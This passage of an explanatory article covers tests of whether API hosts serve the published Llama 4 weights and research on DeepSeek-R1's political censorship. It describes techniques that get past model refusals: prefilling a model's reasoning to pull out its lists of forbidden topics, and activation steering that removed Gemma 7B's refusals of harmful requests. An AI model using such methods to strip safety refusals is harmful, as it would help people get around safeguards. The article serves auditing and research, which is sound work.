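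There is also good evidence of faulty hosting. On the day of the release, Willison used OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to several hosting companies, to ask Scout to summarize a long discussion. Scout wrote disconnected sentences and then repeated "The reason)" until it reached its 20,000-token limit. When he later sent the prompt directly to one host, Groq, he got a short but coherent summary that followed his instructions. Two days after the release, Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, acknowledged reports of "mixed quality across different services". He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready and that he expected the public implementations to need several days of adjustment.

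Al-Dahle had an interest in blaming the implementations, but later repairs support him to some extent. One concerned a normalization step in Scout's attention mechanism, the part of a model that decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Attention has several parallel units, called heads, each of which works with its own vectors. A common form of normalization rescales a vector $x$ with $d$ entries as follows:

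$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

vLLM shared this step across heads when it should have kept them separate, so the vectors came out at the wrong scale. Digits, an accounting-software company, reran its own benchmark after vLLM's developers had fixed this and several other things, and Scout's accuracy rose from about 46% to 51.9%. Because the update contained several changes, the gain can't be assigned to any one of them. It does show that people who tested Scout in its first days were measuring vLLM's errors along with the model's ability.

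Another repair involved the RoPE scaling configuration in Meta's official Scout repository, which Unsloth reports was changed after the release. Unsloth says it helped adapt llama.cpp to the change. RoPE, which had also caused trouble in Gemma, encodes token positions as rotations. Scaling slows some of the rotations so that a model can handle texts longer than those it mostly saw in training. A wrong setting is likely to do the most damage on long texts, and Meta had advertised that Scout could read 10 million tokens. Unsloth also lists a problem with $\epsilon$, the small constant in the normalization formula.

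Some of the apparent weakness came from how the answers were scored. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, at first did not accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". The Decoder reported that after the company began accepting them, Scout's overall index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50.

The long-text results are the main evidence that the weights were weaker than Meta claimed. Fiction.live, a website for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow events and characters through a long narrative. With 120,000 tokens of text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than Meta's older Llama 3.3 70B. But these tests date from the first days after the release, when some hosts were still running the models badly, and Scout's position settings changed later. A retest with the corrected files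 would show whether Scout's low score came from its weights or from how it was run. For Maverick, a hosting fault is possible but less likely, because it would have to hurt performance on long texts without lowering ordinary benchmark scores.

Critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Al-Dahle replied, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". vLLM reproduced two scores, but that can't settle the question, because a model that had memorized the answers would score just as well for everyone who downloaded it. Checking the accusation directly would require searching Meta's training data.

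### Testing whether a host runs the published weights

Outsiders can test a hosting company without its cooperation if they have their own working copy of the model. The obvious method is to turn off randomness and check whether the company's copy gives the same answers as theirs. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with 100 prompts on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and the answers from commercial services never matched the local ones exactly. Small numerical differences between chips and inference engines can change one token, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

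Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared many randomly sampled answers instead. Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the published weights and $Q$ the distribution of answers from the host. The test asks whether the two samples differ by more than chance would allow. Counting identical answers works badly, because two random answers of 50 tokens are rarely the same. Gao and colleagues therefore counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt agree:

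$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

They then calculated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P,\, y' \sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Suppose the local copy answers "in New York" and "in New Jersey", while the host answers "by Lake Erie" and "by Lake Huron". The two answers from each source match in two positions, and answers from different sources match in none, so the distance is 2 + 2 − 0 = 4. If both sources produced the same mixture of answers, the terms would roughly cancel. To see how large a distance can arise by chance, the tester repeatedly draws two samples from the local copy, or pools the answers from both sources and splits them at random.

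In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, with an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, or 250 answers per source. With these samples and an allowed false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions with a median probability of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a company adds to its model's text so it can recognize the text later.) The test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, but it was weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

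Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one company) in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama 3 and 3.1 models at nine companies. They accepted an endpoint if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon, two of four at Groq, one of four at Fireworks and one of two at Replicate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, chance would explain fewer than one failure. The endpoints at Azure, Deepinfra, Together AI and Anyscale all passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no host saw the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar in fees paid to the host.

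A failed test does not identify the cause. When Gao and colleagues asked Perplexity's Llama 3 8B to continue a paragraph about a book of film interviews, all three continuations they printed named St. Martin's Press as the publisher and 1988 as the year. The reference weights gave more varied answers, so Perplexity's version was less random. Different sampling settings could explain this, as could changed weights. Perplexity's version was about as far from Meta's weights as Llama 3 8B was from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

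### Where the statistical tests fail

A host could secretly save money by compressing the model only slightly, or by using a cheaper version for only some requests. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, it flagged a difference no more often than it would by chance. The 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported is a median that includes easier cases, such as watermarks and 4-bit compression.

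Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the host. The MMD test repeats each prompt, which a dishonest host could notice and respond to by sending those requests to the genuine model. For each prompt, Zhu and colleagues generate 100 answers with their own copy. They score every answer, including the host's, by how far down the local model's list of probable next tokens its words tend to lie. If $a_i$ of the $m$ local answers to prompt $i$ score lower than the host's answer and $b_i$ score the same, the host's rank is

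$$r_i = \frac{a_i + U_i\, b_i}{m}$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host samples less randomly than it should, its answers contain fewer improbable words and the ranks bunch near 0.

This test detected 4-bit versions of three models somewhat better than MMD did on ordinary user prompts. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 or Mistral 7B. The new test was less affected by a harmless difference. MMD flagged Hugging Face's hosted version of Mistral 7B every time because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged it 21% of the time, close to the 19%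 for their own test.

LMArena's published comparisons would have suited this method because they contain single answers to many prompts. Anyone able to run the released Maverick could have generated 100 answers to each prompt and checked where the experimental version's answer ranked among them. They would also have needed LMArena's system prompt and sampling settings, to rule those out as the cause of any difference.

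*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed when a host swaps the model only some of the time. If the host uses the substitute for a share $\epsilon$ of requests, and each answer from the substitute gives it away with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no sign in $m$ requests is about $e^{-\epsilon q m}$. To keep the chance of missing the substitution below $\delta$, a tester needs

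$$m^* = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q}$$

If a substitute answers 20% of requests, each of its answers has a 10% chance of being recognized, and the tester accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the test needs about 150 requests. However, $q$ is hard to know in advance. In the paper's experiments, how easily compression could be detected depended on both the model and the prompts, and small changes in temperature were undetectable.

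Users of closed models have no weights to compare against, but they can use the developer's own service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the MMD test in this way to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One service's answers, sold as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, were statistically different from OpenAI's. According to the paper, a service that passes may still differ from the official one, because the test covers only the prompts the investigators tried.

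Hosts could make it easier to check which model they are running. Some return the probability of each token the model generates, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software, although these probabilities vary a little between engines and chips. Secure hardware could go further by certifying which program and weights it is running. When Cai and colleagues tested such hardware with Llama 3 8B, it reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. Both methods require the host's cooperation.

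Applying any of these tests to Llama 4 in its first week would have been difficult. A tester needs a trustworthy local copy, and Maverick was too large for most people to run. A local copy in vLLM could have had the same normalization error as the host's, and the two would then have matched even though both were wrong. Because Scout's settings were later revised, a host that had faithfully copied Meta's files on 5 April could also differ from a reference built on the later files, so a tester has to record which version of the files each side uses.

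## Finding out which political topics DeepSeek-R1 refuses

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company's app would not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and many other political subjects, and users sometimes saw an answer appear and then vanish. People disagreed about whether the downloadable model would refuse too. Anyone could avoid a filter on DeepSeek's servers by running R1 elsewhere, but if the weights produced the refusals, every copy would have them, including those that other companies built into their products.

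### Telling a filter from a refusal

A filter is a separate program that blocks a question or deletes an answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe one on Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu. Certain questions triggered a message suggesting a new topic, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. DeepSeek's API, which lets other programs use its models, seems to have a filter too. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent it 646 political topics. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of them and an empty reply for another eight.

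A downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 comes without the app's filters. If it refuses a question with no special instructions in the prompt, the refusal comes from the weights. An answer to a question that the app refuses is harder to interpret, because the app may be using a filter or running a different model.

Many people who tried R1 at home were running one of six smaller models that DeepSeek had distilled from it. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. The distilled models have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, and their names all begin with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill". Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, later gave these six models 10,030 English questions that the full R1 censors, and the distilled models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them. Someone who asked a small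 model about Taiwan would almost certainly have got a normal answer, and could easily have concluded that DeepSeek's servers did all the censoring.

The larger models also censor their answers when run outside DeepSeek's servers. Naseh and colleagues report that R1's censorship persists when people run the model privately. They also put the 10,030 questions to V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in training R1, on Microsoft's Azure service. V3 gave 1,296 stock answers favourable to China and 48 refusals, which together made up 13.4% of its responses. Microsoft had no obvious reason to add a filter that praises China, so these answers very probably came from the weights. Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right, because DeepSeek's service adds a filter to a model that already censors its answers.

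### Lists of sensitive questions

Ian Webster, an engineer at the software-testing company Promptfoo, ran one of the first large tests, while DeepSeek's app was at the top of the US App Store. *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* describes his method and results. He wrote questions about subjects such as Taiwanese independence and the Cultural Revolution, then generated more automatically until he had 1,360, or about 20 per topic. He sent them to the full R1 through OpenRouter, the forwarding service that Willison used for Llama 4. R1's censored answers skipped the reasoning, so he counted every answer without reasoning as censored. By that count, R1 censored 1,156 of the questions, or about 85%.

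Webster's published settings did not specify a host, so his test alone could not rule out a host's filter. Missing reasoning is also an imprecise sign of censorship. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) checked it on one of the distilled models and found that 96% of refusals lacked reasoning, but only 60% of answers without reasoning were refusals. The rest included short, harmless replies and longer answers that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official position. Webster was right to count the longer answers as censorship.

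The choice of questions was a bigger problem. One was how to bypass media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, and a cautious model from any country might refuse to help with that. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of Webster's 1,156 questions. Webster had better evidence that China was the trigger, because R1 answered some of the questions once he changed the country to the United States or North Korea.

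Naseh and colleagues tried to remove the questions that other models also refuse. They took their topics from China Digital Times, an organization that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet, and sorted them into 96 categories. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and the team searched large collections of Twitter and Reddit posts for more. They discarded any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama 3 8B flagged as unsafe, asked the full R1 the rest, and kept the 10,030 that it censored. In 97.3% of these cases, R1 gave a stock statement in praise of China or its policies instead of openly refusing. When the team asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, for example, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China.

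The team kept only the questions that R1 censored, so they couldn't use those 10,030 questions to measure how often it censors each topic. To measure that, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories, and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was for the Great Leap Forward, where it censored 20 of the 30.

The same selection affects the team's comparison of languages. After translation, R1 censored 99.57% of the 10,030 questions in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English rate was 100% by design, so no other language could have a higher rate, and the figures can't show whether R1 censors more in English than in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and Farsi is more informative because the team used neither language to choose the questions.

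Qiu and colleagues tested the full R1 through DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. They asked it in Chinese to comment on their 646 topics, which also came from China Digital Times, and on 20 control topics such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui. Apart from the 12 blocked or empty replies, they looked for answers that avoided the subject, using this score:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{topic words in the answer}}{\text{topic words in the reasoning}} \times 100$$

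A score of zero means that R1 mentioned the topic in its reasoning but never in its answer. This happened with 72 sensitive topics, or 11.1%, and with none of the controls. There were only twenty controls, so even if they had the same 11% rate, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that none scored zero. The scores as a whole are firmer evidence, because they were significantly lower for the sensitive topics, both for specific events and for general issues.

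| Study | Model and access | What counted as censored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webster | Full R1 through OpenRouter | No reasoning | 1,156 of 1,360 questions |
| Naseh and colleagues | Full R1 | Stock statement or refusal, without reasoning | Over 90% in 86 of 96 categories |
| Naseh and colleagues | Six distilled models on the team's own hardware | The same, plus refusals and stock statements after some reasoning | 0.15–0.30% of 10,030 questions |
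| Naseh and colleagues | V3 on Azure | Stock statement or refusal | 13.4% of 10,030 questions |
| Qiu and colleagues | Full R1 through DeepSeek's API | Blocked, empty or off-topic answer | 84 of 646 topics |

Naseh's team found high rates of censorship in the full R1 and almost none in the distilled models, so Qiu and colleagues were wrong to attribute the team's higher rates to its testing of distilled models. Part of the difference between the two teams' results comes from how they counted censorship. A stock statement about Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so it would not get a relevance score of zero.

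One conflict is harder to explain. Qiu's team classed 634 topics as neither blocked nor empty, and R1's reasoning mentioned the topic in every case. But R1 skipped the reasoning for nearly all of the Chinese questions from Naseh's team. The two teams asked different questions, and DeepSeek's API may have started the reasoning section for the model. Sending the same questions to the API and to a separate copy of the weights would show how much the service affects the result.

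A longer list would still reveal only the refusals its author thought to test for. Pan and Xu came across an unexpected one when DeepSeek would not respond to a request for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason. China Digital Times is a good guide to what Chinese censors delete, but a model may refuse other subjects and may discuss some that the censors delete. Qiu and colleagues found no censorship, under their definitions, on environmental or technological topics.

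### Having the model name the topics

Rager and colleagues developed a method that does not start from a list of political topics. They call it the Iterated Prefill Crawler, or LLM-crawler in an earlier version. It works like a web crawler, which follows links from one page to find others, except that it uses each refused topic to find more. It repeats four steps:

1. The program picks a term at random from its list, which at first contains only "a sensitive topic". It asks the model to explain the term and prefills the start of the answer, or of the reasoning if the model has any. A typical prefill is "Remember, the full list of forbidden and sensitive topics particularly includes: 1." The model continues the list, and the program keeps the first ten entries, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
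2. The program removes duplicates. It translates Chinese entries into English and compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The team chose the cut-off for similarity using 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
3. The program tests each new term. The model writes six requests for help with the term, in Chinese if the term contains Chinese characters, and then receives these requests without the prefilled list. If it refuses to write or answer at least three of the six, the term counts as refused.
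4. The program adds the refused terms to its list and starts again.

The test in step 3 is essential because a model that has begun a numbered list of forbidden topics will probably continue it with something plausible, whether or not it would refuse those topics in an ordinary conversation. Rager and colleagues first tested terms with simple questions such as "What do you think of [topic]?" These worked for fraud and misinformation but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as a request for the model's personal preferences. They fixed this by having the model write full requests.

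After the crawl, another language model groups the refused terms into topics. The crawled model then picks the more sensitive topic in each of a set of random pairs, and the program turns these choices into ratings, much as LMArena does with votes. The rankings were fairly stable when the team repeated the process with different random pairs. Their average agreement was 0.816, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

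The method works only if the tester can prefill the model's answers. Anyone can do this with downloaded weights, and Anthropic's API allowed it for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Rager and colleagues note that the APIs for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not. The crawler also finds only topics that the model can put into words, so it will miss a topic that the model always refuses but never lists as sensitive.

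### Calibration on a model with public safety data

To find out how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues needed a model whose forbidden topics they already knew. They used Tulu-3-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with published post-training data. Its safety data covers 36 topics in ten categories. The measure is recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{known topics that the crawler found}}{\text{all known topics}}$$

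According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of the 36 topics on Tulu within 1,000 prompts, a recall of 86%. However, the results by category add up to 30, which matches the recall of 0.83 and the six missed topics given in the text. A simpler method, asking the model directly what it refuses, found 28 topics with fewer prompts, so the crawler's considerable extra work gained only two or three topics.

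The crawler's recall of 83% or 86% may not hold for another model, because a method can do well on one model and miss important topics in another. The simpler method found 28 of the 36 topics in Tulu (78%), but Rager and colleagues report that it failed to detect the topics sensitive to the Communist Party in R1-70B, the 70-billion-parameter distilled model.

The crawler's recall could change in the same way, because it varies by topic. It found every Tulu topic in the categories for harmful language, malicious uses, misinformation and privacy. Four of the six topics it missed were requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to describe a dream. None of the ten categories covers Chinese politics, so the test does not measure recall on that subject. Tulu also does not write out its reasoning before answering, so the team had to put the prefilled words in a different place.

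The count of misses may also be too high. Tulu's developers trained it to refuse all 36 topics, but it may not have learned to refuse every one. If it describes a dream when asked, for example, the crawler is right to leave that topic out, yet the calculation counts this as a failure. The sample is also small. Even if the 36 topics were a random sample of all forbidden topics, 31 successes would be compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 71% to 94%.

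Without a known list, investigators could run the crawler twice from different starting terms and see how much the results overlap. If the runs find $n_1$ and $n_2$ topics and share $m$ of them, a standard estimate of the total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Two runs that each found 50 topics, with 40 in common, would suggest a total of about 62. This assumes that every topic is equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, both runs will tend to miss those, and the estimate will be too low.

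### What the crawler found in R1-70B

DeepSeek made R1-70B by training Llama 3.3 70B on R1's outputs. Rager and colleagues used the same settings to crawl R1-70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a retrained version of R1-70B that the search company Perplexity describes as "decensored". All four refused topics such as fraud, weapons and sexual content involving minors. R1-70B also refused topics that Llama and Haiku discussed, including human rights, protests, the Chinese political system, and Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. These additional refusals must have come from DeepSeek's training, since the original Llama model discussed those topics.

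The printed list for R1-70B includes topics that a short list of questions about China could easily miss, such as Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and COVID-19 vaccination. It also includes "Content of internal discussions and meetings", which sounds more like a rule for employees than a political topic. Some entries are clearly errors, such as a Chinese apology for not having learned to answer the question yet and another entry that means "I won't offer it." There are also translation mistakes. In Llama's list, the Chinese word for a Trojan, a kind of malicious software, was translated as "Horse".

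R1-70B is one of the distilled models that Naseh and colleagues tested, and it censored only 0.15% of their 10,030 questions, or about 15. Language may explain much of the conflict with the crawler's results. Naseh's team gave the distilled models English questions, but most of the crawler's terms for R1-70B are in Chinese, and it tested those in Chinese. The wording also differed, since Naseh's team used ready-made questions while the crawler had the model write requests for help. Giving R1-70B the Chinese translations of Naseh's questions would be a simple test of whether language is responsible.

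Until someone does this, the crawler's list is best read as describing R1-70B under the crawler's conditions. It may differ a lot from a list for the full R1, which censored far more of the English questions.

### Comparing Chinese and other models

In a *PNAS Nexus* study, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. Their 145 questions asked for basic information about people, events, laws and organizations, many of them subjects the Chinese government had censored. They asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations through the models' APIs. With Chinese prompts, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The models were from 2023 and 2025, and the paper refers to DeepSeek's only as "DeepSeek", without saying whether it was R1.

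Pan and Xu counted an answer as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule would count most of R1's stock statements as answers, so if the model was R1, the 36% refusal rate probably understates the censorship. Pan and Xu also counted completely wrong answers, and DeepSeek had the highest rate, at about 22%. One of the Chinese models described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

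Pan and Xu think Chinese companies restrict their models to comply with the law. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and many services must pass a security assessment before release. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, 611 services had completed the mandatory registration by November 2025. The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect, which could explain its low refusal rate. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu acknowledge that its academic origins may also have contributed. CEIAS summarizes their results as refusal rates of 30 to 60% for Chinese models, which omits ChatGLM, the model on which the argument about timing depends.

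The most serious alternative explanation is that Chinese models learned from different text. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, while state media are easy to find. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that governments already influence models in this way, without instructing developers. In one of their experiments, an open-weight model gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions after further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports similar patterns across 37 countries.

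American models show this influence too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Multi-part case study on China's media*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* used a text classifier with 91% accuracy and found evidence of censorship bias in every model it tested. A low refusal rate therefore doesn't show that a model is free of Chinese censorship.

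Pan and Xu tried to test the training-text explanation by asking the same questions in English. They reasoned that if Chinese text were the whole cause, models should refuse more in Chinese. The models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese text is not the whole cause, though a model trained largely on Chinese text could carry its refusals over into English.

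Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Deng Xiaoping and China's charity law. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these questions, so it is unlikely that the Chinese models were simply less capable or more cautious about everything. The result is weaker evidence against the influence of training text, because Pan and Xu chose these questions partly by checking that Baidu had information about them, and Chinese training text probably covers those subjects well too.

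Still, a model whose training text lacks a topic should be more likely to invent an answer, as with Liu Xiaobo, than to refuse. R1 had information about the Tiananmen Square protests, and it described them in detail when Rager and colleagues prefilled its reasoning with "I know that". Training text may explain much of the favourable tone and some of the false answers in Chinese models, but it explains their refusals less well.

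Pan and Xu used APIs, so a company's filter could have contributed to its model's refusal rate, as the "Content Exists Risk" errors show for DeepSeek. Investigators can check this for an open-weight model by asking a downloaded copy the same 145 questions. Baidu had not released the weights of the 2023 Ernie Bot, so outsiders could not separate the model's refusals from the filter's.

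## What causes DeepSeek-R1's censorship, and what retraining shows

Much of R1's censorship is in the weights, but its origin is harder to determine. DeepSeek may have trained the model on approved answers or rewarded it for avoiding certain subjects, or R1 may have learned the behavior from its training text or from another model. Researchers have looked for clues in how R1 refuses, what it writes about its own rules, and its internal activity. Perplexity removed the censorship by retraining the model, but that doesn't show where the censorship came from.

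### Skipped reasoning

R1 writes its reasoning between two markers. When it skips the reasoning, as it did in Webster's test, it writes both markers with no reasoning between them. Cyberey and Evans (2025) call this "thought suppression" in *Steering the CensorShip*. The model usually goes on to reason if the first token after the opening marker is a single line break, and usually skips the reasoning if that token is a double line break.

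Cyberey and Evans looked for this pattern in three of the distilled R1 models, all based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used 513 harmful requests, 500 harmless ones and 1,455 on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Most of the sensitive questions came from Webster's collection.

| Distilled model | Skipped reasoning, harmless | Skipped reasoning, harmful | Skipped reasoning, sensitive | Refused, sensitive |
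|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% |
| 7 billion | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| 32 billion | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 43.6% |

The models also refused harmful requests, but they usually reasoned first. The largest one refused 25.7% of harmful requests but skipped its reasoning on only 2.9%. By contrast, nearly all the political refusals came without reasoning. This difference suggests the two kinds of refusal came from different training examples. When the models skipped their reasoning but did not refuse, their answers often followed the Chinese government's position.

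These rates are far higher than those of Naseh and colleagues, who found that the distilled models censored at most 0.30% of their questions. A single line break in the prompt could explain much of the difference. Cyberey and Evans ended each prompt at the marker that opens the reasoning, so the model could still skip the reasoning. DeepSeek recommends adding a line break after the marker, which makes the model reason. If Naseh's team followed that advice, their models could rarely skip it. The two teams also used different questions, so running both sets with and without the line break would show how much it matters.

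### What R1 writes about its own rules

*Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025), published on 31 January, within days of R1's release, audited the model's written reasoning. Rager and Bau asked R1 about the Tiananmen Square protests and wrote the start of its reasoning themselves. R1 then listed subjects it should not mention, including the protests, Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China) and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. In Chinese, the list was more general and began with misconduct by the Chinese government and the Communist Party.

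Rager and Bau almost certainly wrote the start of the passage, including the reference to "my finetuning knowledge", which reads as if R1 were remembering its training. Their method inserts an opening for the model to continue, and the English and Chinese versions have the same opening up to the number 1, where the list begins. They point out that they did not suggest any of the topics, but they did suggest that there was a list and that it came from fine-tuning.

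Even without this prompting, such text would be weak evidence about R1's training. Training changes a model's weights but doesn't leave it a record of the examples to look up. R1 could also have learned what China censors by reading about Chinese censorship. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) summarizes experiments in which R1 was given a text about a censored Chinese AI to continue. R1 often added more examples of censored questions, with an official answer and an "unbiased" one. A model never trained to censor anything might do the same.

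Rager and Bau warned that they did not yet understand how the lists were connected to the model's behaviour. The crawler that Rager later helped develop partly addresses this by checking whether the model refuses to discuss each listed topic. A useful control for the original audit would be to give the same opening to a model that discusses these subjects freely. If that model produced a similar list, R1's list would be weak evidence about how R1 was trained.

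### A direction for refusal

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. While it reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector $h$, a long list of numbers. To find out how refusal differs from compliance, researchers collect a set $R$ of prompts that the model refuses and a set $C$ that it answers. They average the vectors in each set and take the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} h(x) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} h(x)$$

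Suppose the vectors had only two entries, and the averages were (3, 1) for refused prompts and (1, 1) for answered ones. The difference would be (2, 0), because subtracting cancels what the groups have in common and leaves only the first entry, where they differ. The model will probably refuse a new prompt whose vector lies far along the direction $v$.

Cyberey and Evans used a weighted version of this average, in which prompts count more if the model clearly refuses or clearly complies. They applied it to eight models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Yi families, with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts were ordinary harmful and harmless requests, not political questions.

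A direction that only accompanies refusal would also separate the two groups. To test whether this direction helps cause refusal, Cyberey and Evans shifted the models' internal activity both ways along it and had another model judge the answers. Shifting it one way cut Gemma 7B's average probability of refusing harmful requests from 0.94 to 0.02 on one test set. Shifting it the other way raised the model's probability of refusing harmless everyday requests from 0.02 to 1.00. The effect was weaker in some models, such as Llama 2 7B, whose probability of refusing the harmless requests rose from 0.01 to only 0.47. Still, the changes both ways are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals.

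For the distilled R1 models, Cyberey and Evans looked for a different direction, one that separates skipped reasoning from normal reasoning. They scored each prompt using the two possible line breaks:

$$s = p(\text{double line break}) - p(\text{single line break})$$

A score of 1 means that the model is certain to skip its reasoning, and −1 means that it is certain to reason. In the 7-billion-parameter model, politically sensitive prompts had the highest average position along this direction. Shifting the activity changed the probability that the model would reason, and the model then explained why Tiananmen Square is a taboo subject in China, so it had been withholding information.

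R1's answers about Taiwan are harder to interpret. The model first repeated Beijing's position, then acknowledged that the question was complicated. When Cyberey and Evans shifted its internal activity further, it called Taiwan an independent nation. A strong enough shift can therefore change the view a model expresses, as well as get it to state facts it had withheld. The answers at any particular strength don't show what R1 would have said without DeepSeek's post-training.

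The method shows something about how the weights produce censorship, but little about why DeepSeek's training produced those weights. Any model that refuses some prompts and answers others must process them differently somewhere, so researchers could find a direction in its activations that separates the two whether the developer trained the refusals deliberately or the model learned them by accident.

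### Perplexity's retrained model

Perplexity fine-tuned R1 to discuss the censored subjects and released the downloadable weights as R1 1776. According to DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognize these topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts. It prepared a factual answer to each, with reasoning in R1's usual style, and trained R1 on the pairs. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company did not disclose its sources for the answers and reasoning. This makes it difficult for outsiders to check what the model learned in place of the old answers.

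Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. The model card, *R1 1776*, says that human annotators and language models judged whether the answers were evasive or overly sanitized. The original R1 censored about 85% of the sensitive questions and DeepSeek's V3 about 73%, while R1 1776 censored none. OpenAI's o3-mini censored about 1%, so few of the questions were ones that any cautious model would refuse, which is an advantage over Webster's set. But Perplexity designed both the training and the test, so its result may not extend to topics its experts overlooked.

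The retraining hardly affected R1's other abilities, at least on the four public benchmarks that Perplexity used. The largest drop was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, where the score fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of about a third of one problem.

Rager and colleagues later found that the repair could fail after compression. The 16-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter R1 1776 discussed the sensitive political topics, but the 8-bit version refused them again. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, it output empty reasoning and a statement that it could not answer. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been serving the 8-bit version to the public through its API for a time. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The version of the paper that calls the method the Iterated Prefill Crawler still reports the finding, in its abstract.

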